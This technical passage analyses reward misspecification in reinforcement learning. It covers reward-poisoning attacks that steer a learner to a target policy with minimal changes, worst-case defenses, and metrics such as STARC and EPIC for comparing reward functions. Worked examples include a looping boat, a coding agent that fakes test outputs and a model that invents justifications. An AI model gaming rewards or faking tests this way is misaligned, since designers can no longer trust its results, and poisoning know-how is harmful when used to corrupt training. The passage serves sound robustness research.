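A computer can solve the program quickly because a policy's score is a weighted sum of rewards. The weights are the shares of time that the policy spends on each state and action. They don't depend on $R$, so each constraint is a linear inequality in the rewards, like the constraints on prices in the buyer's problem. In a preprint of the defense paper, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) solved a 100-state example in 0.13 seconds on a laptop. Operations researchers had reached a similar description through inverse optimization. Chan and colleagues describe a 2010 paper by Erkin and others that uses this method to infer the rewards in a Markov decision process, and remark that there has been little interaction between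 this literature and the machine-learning one.

The calculation is this easy only for one fully described policy. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) considers a designer who would accept any policy that avoids certain actions in certain states. The designer wants a small change to the reward after which every nearly optimal policy is acceptable and still does well under the original reward. The paper proves that finding even an approximately optimal change is NP-hard. Finding the nearest reward function may therefore be much harder for a partial description of behavior, such as "it never deletes a file", than for a complete policy.

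The margin $\epsilon$ makes the target policy the only optimum, so that the learner can't settle on another policy that ties with it. Backward error allows ties, so we set $\epsilon$ to zero. An example from *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the margin can matter. In each of two states, a system receives a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving to the other state, with a discount factor of 0.9. The attacker wants it to move at every step, and wants the long-run value of moving to exceed that of staying by 1. The smallest change that achieves this swaps the rewards, changing all four by 1. If ties are allowed, it is enough to change each reward by 0.5, which makes them all equal to 0.5. The nearest reward function for which constant movement is optimal therefore makes every other policy optimal too.

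Ma and colleagues also tried subtracting 1 from all four rewards. By their measure, this change is the same size as the attack, but the learner still stayed put, because lowering every reward by the same amount affects every policy equally. An ordinary distance between reward functions counts such harmless changes in full, which is one reason researchers have designed special metrics for rewards.

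In the larger tests, small changes to the rewards were enough to redirect the learner. One test used a grid with two exits, worth 1 and 2. Each step subtracted 1 from the total reward, and the exit worth 1 was close enough to be the better choice. The attack sent the agent to the farther exit with a change about 3 percent as large as the original rewards. In another test, a simulated vehicle learned from 400 recorded rewards to drive to a particular point. A change of 0.6 percent made it drive to a point one unit away.

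### Why single-action deviations suffice

The program compares the target only with policies that differ from it in the action chosen in one state, rather than with every other policy. One of the grid worlds in the defense paper has 18 states and 4 actions, so there are about 69 billion policies that choose one action per state, but only 54 of them differ from the target in a single state.

To see why these comparisons are enough, we need the notion of advantage. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the gain in long-run value from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. It is zero for the action that $\pi$ itself would take. For any two policies that choose one action per state,

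$$\rho(\pi')-\rho(\pi)=\sum_s \mu^{\pi'}(s)\,A^{\pi}\big(s,\pi'(s)\big),$$

where $\mu^{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi'$ spends in state $s$. These shares are never negative. If no action has a positive advantage over $\pi$, the sum can't be positive, so no policy beats $\pi$. If some policy does beat $\pi$, then at least one term is positive, and adopting that one action is already an improvement.

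Because this check covers every state, it also detects changes that help only in combination. Suppose a driver would lose time by turning onto a side road unless the driver then crossed a bridge that the current policy avoids. Turning onto the side road has a negative advantage, because under the current policy the driver would then avoid the bridge. But crossing has a positive advantage once the driver is at the bridge, so the check finds the mistake there.

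A comparison of scores detects a deviation at the bridge only if the driver sometimes gets there. Rakhsha et al. and Banihashem et al. therefore assume that every policy visits every state. Without this assumption, their program may have no solution when $\epsilon$ is positive, because a deviation in a state that the system never visits leaves the score unchanged. Ma et al. avoid the problem by comparing long-run values in each state separately.

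### The advantage bound

Advantages also provide a recipe for making any policy optimal. For a policy that picks one action per state, subtract every positive advantage from the corresponding reward:

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\max\{0,\,A^\pi(s,a)\}.$$

The policy's own actions have zero advantage, so their rewards don't change, and neither does the policy's long-run value in any state. Actions that had a positive advantage now tie with the policy's choice, so no action has a positive advantage and $\pi$ is optimal for $R'$. If we measure the change in reward by its largest component, the backward error of any policy is therefore at most its largest advantage.

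If a policy chooses at random, some of the actions it might take have negative advantages, and we must also raise their rewards until those actions tie with the others. The changes in each state average to zero under the policy's own probabilities, so its long-run value again stays the same.

Rakhsha and colleagues derived their upper bound in the same way, by leaving the target policy's own rewards alone and lowering the others. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an extended version of their paper, covers discounted rewards and also gives a lower bound. With no margin, and after we drop a term that can only strengthen the lower bound, the result is

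$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,A_{\max}\ \le\ \text{backward error}\ \le\ A_{\max},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage. The lower bound holds because changing every reward by at most $\delta$ changes any long-run value by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. An advantage is the difference between two such values, so it can fall by at most twice that much.

At a discount factor of 0.99, the two bounds differ by a factor of 200, so the backward error can be far below the largest advantage. In a world that never ends, changing rewards by half the largest advantage is always enough to make the policy optimal, because one can lower the competing rewards by that amount and raise the policy's own rewards by the same amount. In the earlier shortcut example, the backward error of 0.01 equals this bound, since it is half the proper action's advantage.

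### A boat race

Suppose that at every step a boat can either finish a race or go around a loop. The designers' reward function gives 10 for finishing, which ends the episode, and 0 for looping. The trained boat loops forever and gets a return of 0. The best policy gets 10, so the trained boat's regret is 10 at every discount factor.

To find the backward error, raise the reward for looping by $\delta$ and lower the reward for finishing by $\delta$. Looping forever is now worth $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ and finishing is worth $10-\delta$. The two are equal when

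$$\delta=\frac{10\,(1-\gamma)}{2-\gamma}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.95 this is 10/21, or about 0.48. It falls as the discount factor rises, because a boat that gives more weight to the future collects the small bonus for longer. At 0.999, a bonus of 0.01 at every step adds up to 10.

| Discount factor | Regret | Change to each reward before the finish | Change to each reward, including those after the finish | Change to the utility of each whole trajectory |
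|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.476 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.099 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 5 |

In the last column, each complete course of events is one option with its own utility. The choice is then free, so the backward error is half the regret. In the fourth column, the end of the race is a state where the boat stays forever and receives a reward of 0 per step, which we may also change. Lowering that reward makes finishing less attractive, so all the other changes can be smaller.

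The boat behaves the same way in every case, so the number depends on what counts as the data of the problem. The right choice of data depends on where errors in the objective come from. If programmers assign a reward to each event and can't specify the reward for a lap to within 0.01, then at a discount factor of 0.999 their specification doesn't rule out looping forever. If people instead watch recordings of whole races and rate each from 0 to 10, they would have to misjudge some races by 5 points, far outside the designers' tolerance, before looping became the best choice.

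Ma and colleagues' upper bound is more useful here than the advantage bound. The boat's largest advantage is 10, because finishing now is worth that much more than looping forever, so the advantage bound is 21 times the true figure at a discount factor of 0.95. Ma and colleagues instead use the loss from taking the wrong action once and acting optimally afterwards. For the boat, this is only 0.5, the loss from finishing one step late, so their upper bound is $\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\times 0.5\approx 0.49$.

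One could also hold the rewards fixed and change how the world responds to actions. Rakhsha and colleagues studied attacks of this kind and found that they are not always possible. For example, no change to what happens after each action can make it optimal for the boat to loop forever while the finishing action has a reward of 10 and the looping action has a reward of 0. The boat's behavior is, however, close to optimal for a slightly different objective.

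### Planning when someone may have altered the reward

So far we have started from the true reward and looked for the altered one. A system in training may have the opposite problem, since it sees only the altered reward and must perform well under the true one. Banihashem and colleagues propose that it consider every true reward from which a cost-minimizing attacker would have produced what it sees, and choose the policy with the best worst-case score over that set:

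$$\max_\pi\ \min_R\ \rho_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R \text{ being the cheapest successful alteration of } R,$$

where $\hat R$ is the reward that the system observes.

Their example with a single state and seven actions shows why this can work. The best action is worth 10, another is worth 9, and the attacker's target is worth 3. To put the target 1 ahead with the smallest change under $p=2$, the attacker lowers the 10 and the 9 to 7 and raises the 3 to 8. An attacker who minimizes the change stops as soon as the target leads by the required margin, so the two actions exactly 1 behind are the ones the attacker may have lowered. The attack also adds to the target exactly what it takes from the other two, so the three rewards still total 22. Picking one of the three at random therefore earns 22/3, or about 7.3, on average under both the altered and the true reward. Without the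 defense, the system would pick the target and earn 3.

In larger problems, a linear program finds the policy with the highest score under $\hat R$, subject to one constraint for each suspicious action. Each constraint requires the policy's pattern of visits to match the pattern that follows from that action at least as well as it matches the target's. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy scores at least as well under the true reward as under the altered one. The system has the altered reward, so it can calculate this minimum score in advance.

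They illustrate it on a chain of four states. The agent can go left or right, and one time in ten it ends up somewhere else. The best policy mostly moves back and forth between the two middle states, where the reward is 0.5. The attacker wants the agent to go right in every state. It would then spend about four-fifths of its time in the last state, where the true reward is −0.5.

| Score under | Optimal policy | Target policy | Defense policy |
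|---|---|---|---|
| true reward | 0.34 | −0.42 | 0.03 |
| altered reward | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The attack changes four of the eight rewards. It lowers one that the target policy itself collects, because competing policies collect that reward more often. The defense policy goes left 94 percent of the time in the third state, where the target policy always goes right, and recovers more than half of the loss caused by the attack.

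The method depends heavily on having a suitable upper limit on the attacker's margin. If the limit is too low, the defense selects the target policy. If it is too high and nobody has tampered with the reward, the system gives up some performance unnecessarily. The way the attack's size is measured also matters. When only the largest single change counts, the attacker can alter the other rewards by the same amount without making the attack count as larger, so the altered reward may reveal very little about the true one. Banihashem and colleagues prove that in some problems no policy then has any guaranteed minimum score. In the 2021 preprint they also prove that, even with $p=2$, there are problems in which no defense can guarantee regret much below half that of the target policy.

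Honest mistakes in a reward function are unlikely to have the structure this defense relies on. Designers who misjudge the value of a lap aren't trying to make some policy optimal with the smallest possible change to the rewards, so their errors won't leave a set of actions exactly tied for second place. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the altered rewards, the noise broke such ties and the defense did worse, though still better than no defense. Designers could use the worst-case approach for honest mistakes, but they would have to supply the set of plausible true rewards themselves.

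### When no cheap change works

The advantage bound shows that any policy can become optimal if every state and action has its own reward that we can change freely. The rewards for Ma and colleagues' vehicle can't be changed this freely, because the learner assumes that costs are a quadratic function of position, velocity and force. With such costs, the best way to steer is always a linear function of position and velocity. A policy that steers in any other way isn't optimal for any admissible cost, so its structured backward error is infinite.

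*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for a broader class of problems, linear Markov decision processes, where the reward for an action is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and the transition probabilities have a similar form. The attacker tampers with rewards during training, and each altered reward uses some of a budget. An attack counts as efficient if the learner follows the target policy in nearly all training episodes and the total budget used grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

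The test searches for new weights under which the target policy's action beats every alternative by at least $\epsilon$ in each state that the policy visits. The new weights must stay within a size limit and leave the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged. An attack can succeed with a small total change to the rewards if and only if the largest achievable $\epsilon$ is positive. The rewards for the target policy's actions must stay fixed because a successfully misled learner collects them in almost every episode, so the attacker would have to keep altering them. Altering the rewards for other actions adds little to the total change, since the learner soon stops taking those actions.

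For example, suppose a courier earns 0.5 per parcel and can carry one parcel or two, and the attacker wants the courier to carry one. Keeping the pay for one parcel at 0.5 fixes the rate, so two parcels always pay 1. The largest achievable $\epsilon$ is −0.5, and no attack can succeed with little manipulation of the rewards. In our terms, the structured backward error of carrying one parcel is infinite. If the rate may change, the nearest rate that makes carrying one parcel optimal is zero, which leaves the courier indifferent between the loads. If each load had its own reward, lowering the pay for two parcels to 0.5 would be enough.

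The test is slightly stricter than backward error because it requires the target to be strictly best. When the largest $\epsilon$ is exactly zero, the target can tie for best, so its structured backward error may be finite even though no attack can succeed with little manipulation. The buyer's order of 5 tonnes from each supplier could likewise only tie for best.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car on a hill and a pendulum. None of the tasks is linear, so they first trained a network to find features that made each one approximately linear. They then attacked 100 of the resulting versions for each verdict, over up to 20,000 episodes.

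| Task | Attack reached its goal where the test predicted success | Attack missed its goal where the test predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were good, but they applied to the learned features rather than to the tasks. Training is partly random, so different runs produced different features for the same task and could lead to different conclusions about robustness. A policy that no small change of reward could produce under one set of features might require only a small change under another. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore caution that a finding of robustness may not hold in the original environment.

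## Theorems that bound the distance between two objectives

The size of the difference between two reward functions can be a misleading measure of how far apart two objectives are, because it counts harmless changes in full. Ma and colleagues' two-state example showed this.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two simpler cases. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the rewards enormously but leaves the ranking of policies the same. The rewards $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ differ very little, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other. A useful distance would be zero in the first case and as large as possible in the second.

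### Changes that leave the ranking of policies intact

In potential shaping, we assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When the system leaves a state, it loses the reward it gained by arriving there. Over a whole trajectory, everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. For example, at a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of 10 in every state lowers every reward by 1.

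In Ma and colleagues' two-state world, staying earns a reward of 1 and moving earns 0. We label the states A and B, and give A a potential of 0 and B a potential of 10.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Both, after canonicalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay in A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| move from A to B | 0 | 9 | −0.5 |
| stay in B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| move from B to A | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |

The best policy is still to stay put, even though the shaped rewards seem to favor moving to B. Moving to B gives a reward of 9, and moving back gives a reward of −10.

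Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also harmless. So is moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. For example, if an action leads to either of two places with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 have the same effect as 5 and 5. Redistribution also lets us assign any reward to a transition that never happens. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

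### Building a STARC metric

A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metric removes the harmless differences between two reward functions and then measures the distance between what is left.

It begins by canonicalizing each reward function, which means replacing it with a standard representative of all the reward functions that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is to choose any fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and compute

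$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the long-run value of following $\pi$ from state $s$ and $S'$ is the random next state. Skalse and colleagues call this value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. It is the advantage from the previous section. In the two-state world, random behavior is worth 5 from either state under the original rewards, so staying has an advantage of $1 + 4.5 - 5 = 0.5$. Under the shaped rewards, random behavior is worth 5 from A and −5 from B, but the advantages are the same, as the last column of the table shows.

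Next, we divide the canonical rewards by their overall size, which removes differences of scale. If they are all zero, which means every policy is equally good, we leave them unchanged. We then measure the distance between the two results. Skalse and colleagues allow many choices of size and distance. If we use ordinary straight-line length for both and halve the result, distances run from 0 to 1. Two objectives that rank policies the same way are at distance 0, and exact opposites are at distance 1. An objective under which all policies are equally good is at distance 0.5 from every objective under which they are not.

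Suppose a second objective in the two-state world gives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in A and 0 otherwise. Its canonical rewards, in the order of the table, are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. These are orthogonal to the original objective's canonical rewards, so the distance is about 0.71.

### Soundness and completeness

A small distance should guarantee a small loss. Skalse and colleagues call a distance $d$ *sound* if there is a constant $U$ such that, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ and all policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$,

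$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2)\ \le\ U\cdot\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the values of a policy under the two reward functions. The inequality limits the loss under $R_1$ from replacing $\pi_1$ with a policy that scores at least as high under $R_2$. It measures that loss relative to the difference in value between the best and worst policies, because a loss of 1 matters little when they differ by 1,000.

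The condition covers every such pair of policies, including pairs in which neither is optimal. Including those pairs makes a large difference in the two-state world. If the system is equally likely to start in A or B, the policy that is optimal for being in A stays in A and moves there from B. It earns 9.5 under the original rewards, only 0.5 less than the best policy. But always staying and always moving tie under the objective of being in A, even though they earn 10 and 0 under the original rewards. An optimizer using that objective to choose between these two could therefore replace the best policy with the worst.

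A distance is *complete* if a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible. There must be a constant $L > 0$ such that, whatever $R_1$ and $R_2$ are, we can find a policy $\pi_1$ and a replacement $\pi_2$ that $R_2$ ranks at least as high, for which

$$\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\cdot L\cdot d(R_1,R_2)\ \le\ J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2).$$

The distance must also be zero between two objectives if each one gives all policies equal value. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions.

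The reason is geometric. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so each policy is a point in the space of possible weights, and each objective is a direction in which value increases. Canonicalizing removes the part of the reward function that makes no difference between policies, and normalizing removes differences in length, so only the angle between the two directions remains. If the angle is small, a change of policy that increases value under one objective can't decrease it much under the other. If the angle is large, a change of policy can leave value under $R_2$ the same and reduce it under $R_1$. Such a change is possible because the set of policies contains a small ball.

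It follows that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. Let $W$ be the worst loss for a given pair of objectives, as a share of the range under $R_1$. If $d_1$ is complete with constant $L_1$ and $d_2$ is sound with constant $U_2$, then

$$L_1\,d_1 \;\le\; W \;\le\; U_2\,d_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_1 \le \frac{U_2}{L_1}\,d_2.$$

Exchanging $d_1$ and $d_2$ gives the opposite inequality. (If all policies have the same value under $R_1$, we can swap the two objectives.) Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics. But the constants depend on the environment, and the theorem doesn't show that they are close to 1. Two metrics could differ by a factor of 1,000 and still satisfy both inequalities.

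### EPIC, DARD and moves that never happen

The earliest distance of this kind is EPIC, or Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed it to replace the usual test of a learned reward function, which is to train a policy on it and see how well the policy does. That test is expensive, and a bad result may be the fault of the training rather than the reward. EPIC canonicalizes without any knowledge of how the environment works:

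$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn independently at random. The averages cancel the potentials. EPIC then computes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two canonical reward functions. With the same weighting of transitions throughout, this is half the straight-line distance between normalized rewards, so EPIC differs from the metric described above mainly in how it canonicalizes.

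Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for $R_B$ has a regret under $R_A$ of at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The constant $K$ measures how poorly the sampled transitions cover the ones that the optimal policies make. With uniform sampling, $K$ can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, the factor multiplying $\|R_A\|_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$ could exceed a million.

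Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete in their sense. EPIC counts rewards for transitions that never happen. Suppose two reward functions for a home robot are exact opposites on everything the robot can do, but both assign an enormous reward to teleporting across the room. EPIC assigns them a small distance, although the best policy under one is the worst under the other. The regret bound still holds, but only because the teleportation reward makes $\|R_A\|_2$ enormous.

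Because EPIC ignores the environment, its guarantee also applies to environments that nobody has tested, but it cannot guarantee a minimum loss. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between rewards can guarantee one in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the system does, and the reward depends only on that state, no policy has any regret under any such reward function. STARC metrics avoid this problem because each is defined for a particular environment, and in this one any two such reward functions would be at distance zero.

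Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, tried to exclude impossible transitions, since a learned reward function can give them arbitrary values. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from a model of the environment. Some impossible transitions remain, because its last term pairs states that can follow $s$ with states that can follow $s'$. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that follow a fixed cycle whatever the system does. In it, two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions rank all policies the same way, but the DARD between them is positive. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a bound on regret.

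Another problem arises when the data cover only some of the transitions. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) simulated a world with eight states in which EPIC's canonical reward for a given transition should always be zero. The estimates were zero with complete data, but their standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77 percent missing. The paper's own distance, SRRD, adds terms so that most of the averages use transitions likely to be in the data, and its estimates varied less. SRRD also has an upper bound on regret. Nyanhongo and colleagues object to STARC metrics because computing value functions can take nearly as much computation as the policy training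 that a direct comparison should avoid.

### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions, using 192 randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions each. Nearly all random pairs are unrelated, so they also moved from one reward function to the other in 16 steps to get some close pairs. For each pair, they computed the regret under one reward function of using the policy that is optimal for the other, and averaged the two directions.

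| Distance, using ordinary straight-line length | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| plain subtraction | 0.304 |
| normalizing only | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, with VAL | 0.856 |

Canonicalizing with VAL but not normalizing gave only 0.146, worse than plain subtraction. Measuring length by the sum of absolute values raised the STARC result to 0.873. DARD reached 0.861 with its best combination, slightly above the STARC result in the table, while the normalized versions of EPIC ranged from 0.052 to 0.830. The best distance scored 0.876 but was not strictly a STARC metric, because it did not remove redistribution. STARC's advantage was therefore consistent, but smaller than the effect of choosing a poor measure of length. The tests measured only the regret of optimal policies, which can be much smaller than the worst case in the theorems.

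Skalse and colleagues also tried a STARC metric on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions. They had to estimate the distances from samples. They did not halve the distances, so the scale ran from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| true reward with potential shaping | 0.90 |
| true reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
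| random reward | 1.38 |
| negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the true distance in the first row is 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because the calculation adds up absolute values, so errors never cancel. This can't explain the last row, where the true distance is 2 and the estimate is too small. A more likely explanation for both rows is that separate errors in the two canonical rewards make them look unrelated, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart. Such estimates can rank candidate objectives, but an estimate of 0.90 is not evidence that two objectives differ.

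### Bounds on the distance to the effective objective

We can derive two bounds that none of these papers states for intended and effective objectives. The first is a triangle bound. A STARC metric measures distances between points in a space, so going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Let $I$, $S$ and $E$ be the intended, specified and effective objectives. Then

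$$d(I,E)\ \le\ d(I,S) + d(S,E).$$

Gleave and colleagues take the same step when they compare learned rewards with a proxy that is easy to obtain instead of a true reward that is hard to obtain. Rescaling or shaping the specified reward can increase the earlier sum for ordinary distances, $\eta + \delta$, but not this one. If the specified objective is within 0.10 of the intended one and the effective objective is within 0.05 of the specified one, the effective objective is within 0.15 of the intended one.

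Rearranging the same inequality gives $d(I,E) \ge d(I,S) - d(S,E)$. If the specification is far from what the designers want, training that follows it closely must produce an effective objective that is also far from what they want.

The triangle bound requires all the distances to come from the same metric. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) recommends choosing the measure according to what the reward is for, such as planning in a particular environment. Some of its measures are not metrics, so the triangle bound can fail for them.

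The other bound uses regret. Suppose a policy $\pi$ has regret $r$ under the intended objective, and let $E$ be any objective for which $\pi$ is optimal. Then $E$ ranks $\pi$ at least as high as the policy that is best for $I$. Soundness applies to this pair of policies and gives

$$d(I,E)\ \ge\ \frac{r}{U\cdot\big(\max_{\pi'} J_I(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J_I(\pi')\big)}.$$

Observed regret therefore rules out every effective objective within a certain distance of the intended one, which gives a lower bound on the backward error in this metric. Computing that bound requires a value for $U$, but the proof of the soundness theorem shows only that a suitable constant exists.

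We can work out the constant for a single choice. Suppose a coding agent can repair a program, admit failure or fake the test outputs, and the designers value these at 1, 0.5 and 0. Canonicalizing then just means subtracting the average value from each. If we use Euclidean length and halve the distances, a constant of 2 is enough for the bound to hold for this intended objective.

| Behavior | Regret | Minimum distance from the bound | Distances of objectives that make it optimal |
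|---|---|---|---|
| always repairs | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.71 |
| always admits failure | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 to 0.97 |
| always fakes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 to 1 |

The last column leaves out the indifferent objective, which makes every behavior optimal and is at distance 0.5. For an agent that always fakes, it is the nearest effective objective, and its distance equals the bound. If we allow the indifferent objective, the backward error in this metric is at most 0.5.

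### Why behavior gives no matching upper bound

An agent that always repairs has no regret, but an objective at distance 0.71 from the intended one fits its behavior equally well. That objective assigns faking the same value as repairing, and admitting failure the lowest value. From behavior alone, we can determine how near the closest effective objective is, but we cannot bound the distance to a particular one, such as one the agent might follow elsewhere.

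Gleave and colleagues give the same kind of example, in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, but an agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both would go to A, but if A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in the simplest environments, objectives with exactly the same optimal policies can be a positive distance apart, and they expect the largest such distance will usually be "quite large".

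Observing more choices narrows the range. Suppose we also watch the coding agent on programs that it can't repair. If it admits failure, any objective consistent with both choices ranks the options as the designers do, and the largest possible distance falls from 0.71 to 0.26. If it fakes the outputs, the distance is between 0.26 and 0.71, unless the objective is indifferent.

Another kind of extra knowledge is how the system's behavior depends on its objective. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value. Suppose the coding agent repairs 66.5 percent of the time, admits failure 24.5 percent and fakes 9 percent. Each option is about 2.7 times as likely as the next, so the gaps in value between them must be equal. They are also equal for the designers, so the distance to the intended objective is practically zero. Skalse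 and Abate prove that if an agent is Boltzmann-rational, its policy determines its objective up to distance zero. The same is true if it maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

This requires a correct model of the agent. For a Boltzmann-rational model, the exact result still holds if the model has the wrong temperature, the setting that controls how random the choices are, but not if it is wrong in any other way. Skalse and Abate also show that none of the three standard models, including perfect optimality, is reliable when the observed policy differs slightly from what the model predicts.

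Even a correct model guarantees nothing once the environment or the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate prove that two objectives that produce identical behavior under one discount factor can be at the maximum distance of 1 under another, however close the two factors are, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. This is because potential shaping is only sure to preserve behavior at the discount factor it was designed for. In the two-state world, shaping designed for a discount factor of 0.90 with a potential of 1,000 in state B doesn't change behavior at 0.90. At 0.91, it amounts to a penalty of 10 for every step that ends in B, and a potential of −1,000 amounts to a bonus of 10. The original rewards are only 0 and 1, so an agent with the first potential would avoid B and an agent with the second would seek it out.

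## Theorems on when a small error in the objective is costly

Rewards have something like a condition number, which bounds the regret that a small error can cause. The simplest version of this bound requires two reward functions to be close for every action in every state. If they are close only on average, or only on the measured features, there may be no bound.

### Rewards that are close everywhere

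Suppose a system optimizes $\hat R$ instead of the intended reward $R$, and the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. At each step, any policy then earns at most $\varepsilon$ more or less under $\hat R$ than under $R$. With discounting, these differences add up to at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for $R$ and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for $\hat R$. Then

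$$J_R(\pi^*)\;\le\;J_{\hat R}(\pi^*)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;J_R(\hat\pi)+\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The middle inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat R$. The other two each replace one reward function with the other, which changes a policy's value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The factor of 2 appears because the error can make the right policy look worse and the wrong one look better at the same time.

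The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ magnifies the error, as a condition number would. For a language model that answers a single prompt, the factor is 1 and the regret is at most $2\varepsilon$. At a discount factor of 0.99, the factor is 100 and the regret can reach $200\varepsilon$. The earlier shortcut example reaches this limit: each reward changed by 0.01, and the regret was 2.

A factor of 200 is usually less serious than it sounds, because the average loss per step never exceeds $2\varepsilon$. It is serious when the intended reward comes only once, as in the boat race. At a discount factor of 0.999, changes of 0.01 to the reward were enough to make the boat lose its entire prize of 10.

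### Jumps in the optimal policy

The bound limits how much value the system loses, but not how much its behavior changes. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) argues that this difference explains much of the erratic behavior of language models trained by reinforcement learning. When rewards change by at most $\varepsilon$, the optimal long-run value of each action changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, a standard result that Xu restates. No similar bound limits how much the optimal policy changes if two actions tie for best.

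To prove this, Xu raises the optimal value of one tied action by $\varepsilon$ and works out which rewards would produce the new values. An action's optimal value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, so subtracting that discounted value leaves the reward. The new rewards differ from the old ones by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, but the raised action is now the only optimal one in that state, however small $\varepsilon$ is. If the original policy gave ten tied actions equal probability, 90 percent of the probability moves to the raised action.

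Switching between tied actions causes practically no regret. More generally, if two reward functions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other everywhere, switching between their optimal policies causes regret of at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ under either reward function, even if the policies have no action in common.

Xu objects that value is not all that matters for a language model, because people read and use the text itself, and the reward only approximates what they want. Suppose designers value a sound solution at 1 and a correct answer with an invented justification at 0.4. The specified reward checks only the final answer, so both get 1. If sound solutions tend to be longer and a length penalty lowers their reward by an extra 0.001, the optimal model always invents its justifications, and the designers lose 0.6 in value. The small penalty explains why the optimal model changes abruptly,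 but not why the designers lose so much. By the uniform bound, a response that is 0.6 worse can be optimal only if some reward is wrong by at least 0.3.

One can smooth out such jumps by rewarding a policy for entropy, which measures how unpredictable its choices are. If the bonus has weight $\alpha$, Xu proves that a change of at most $\varepsilon$ in the rewards moves at most

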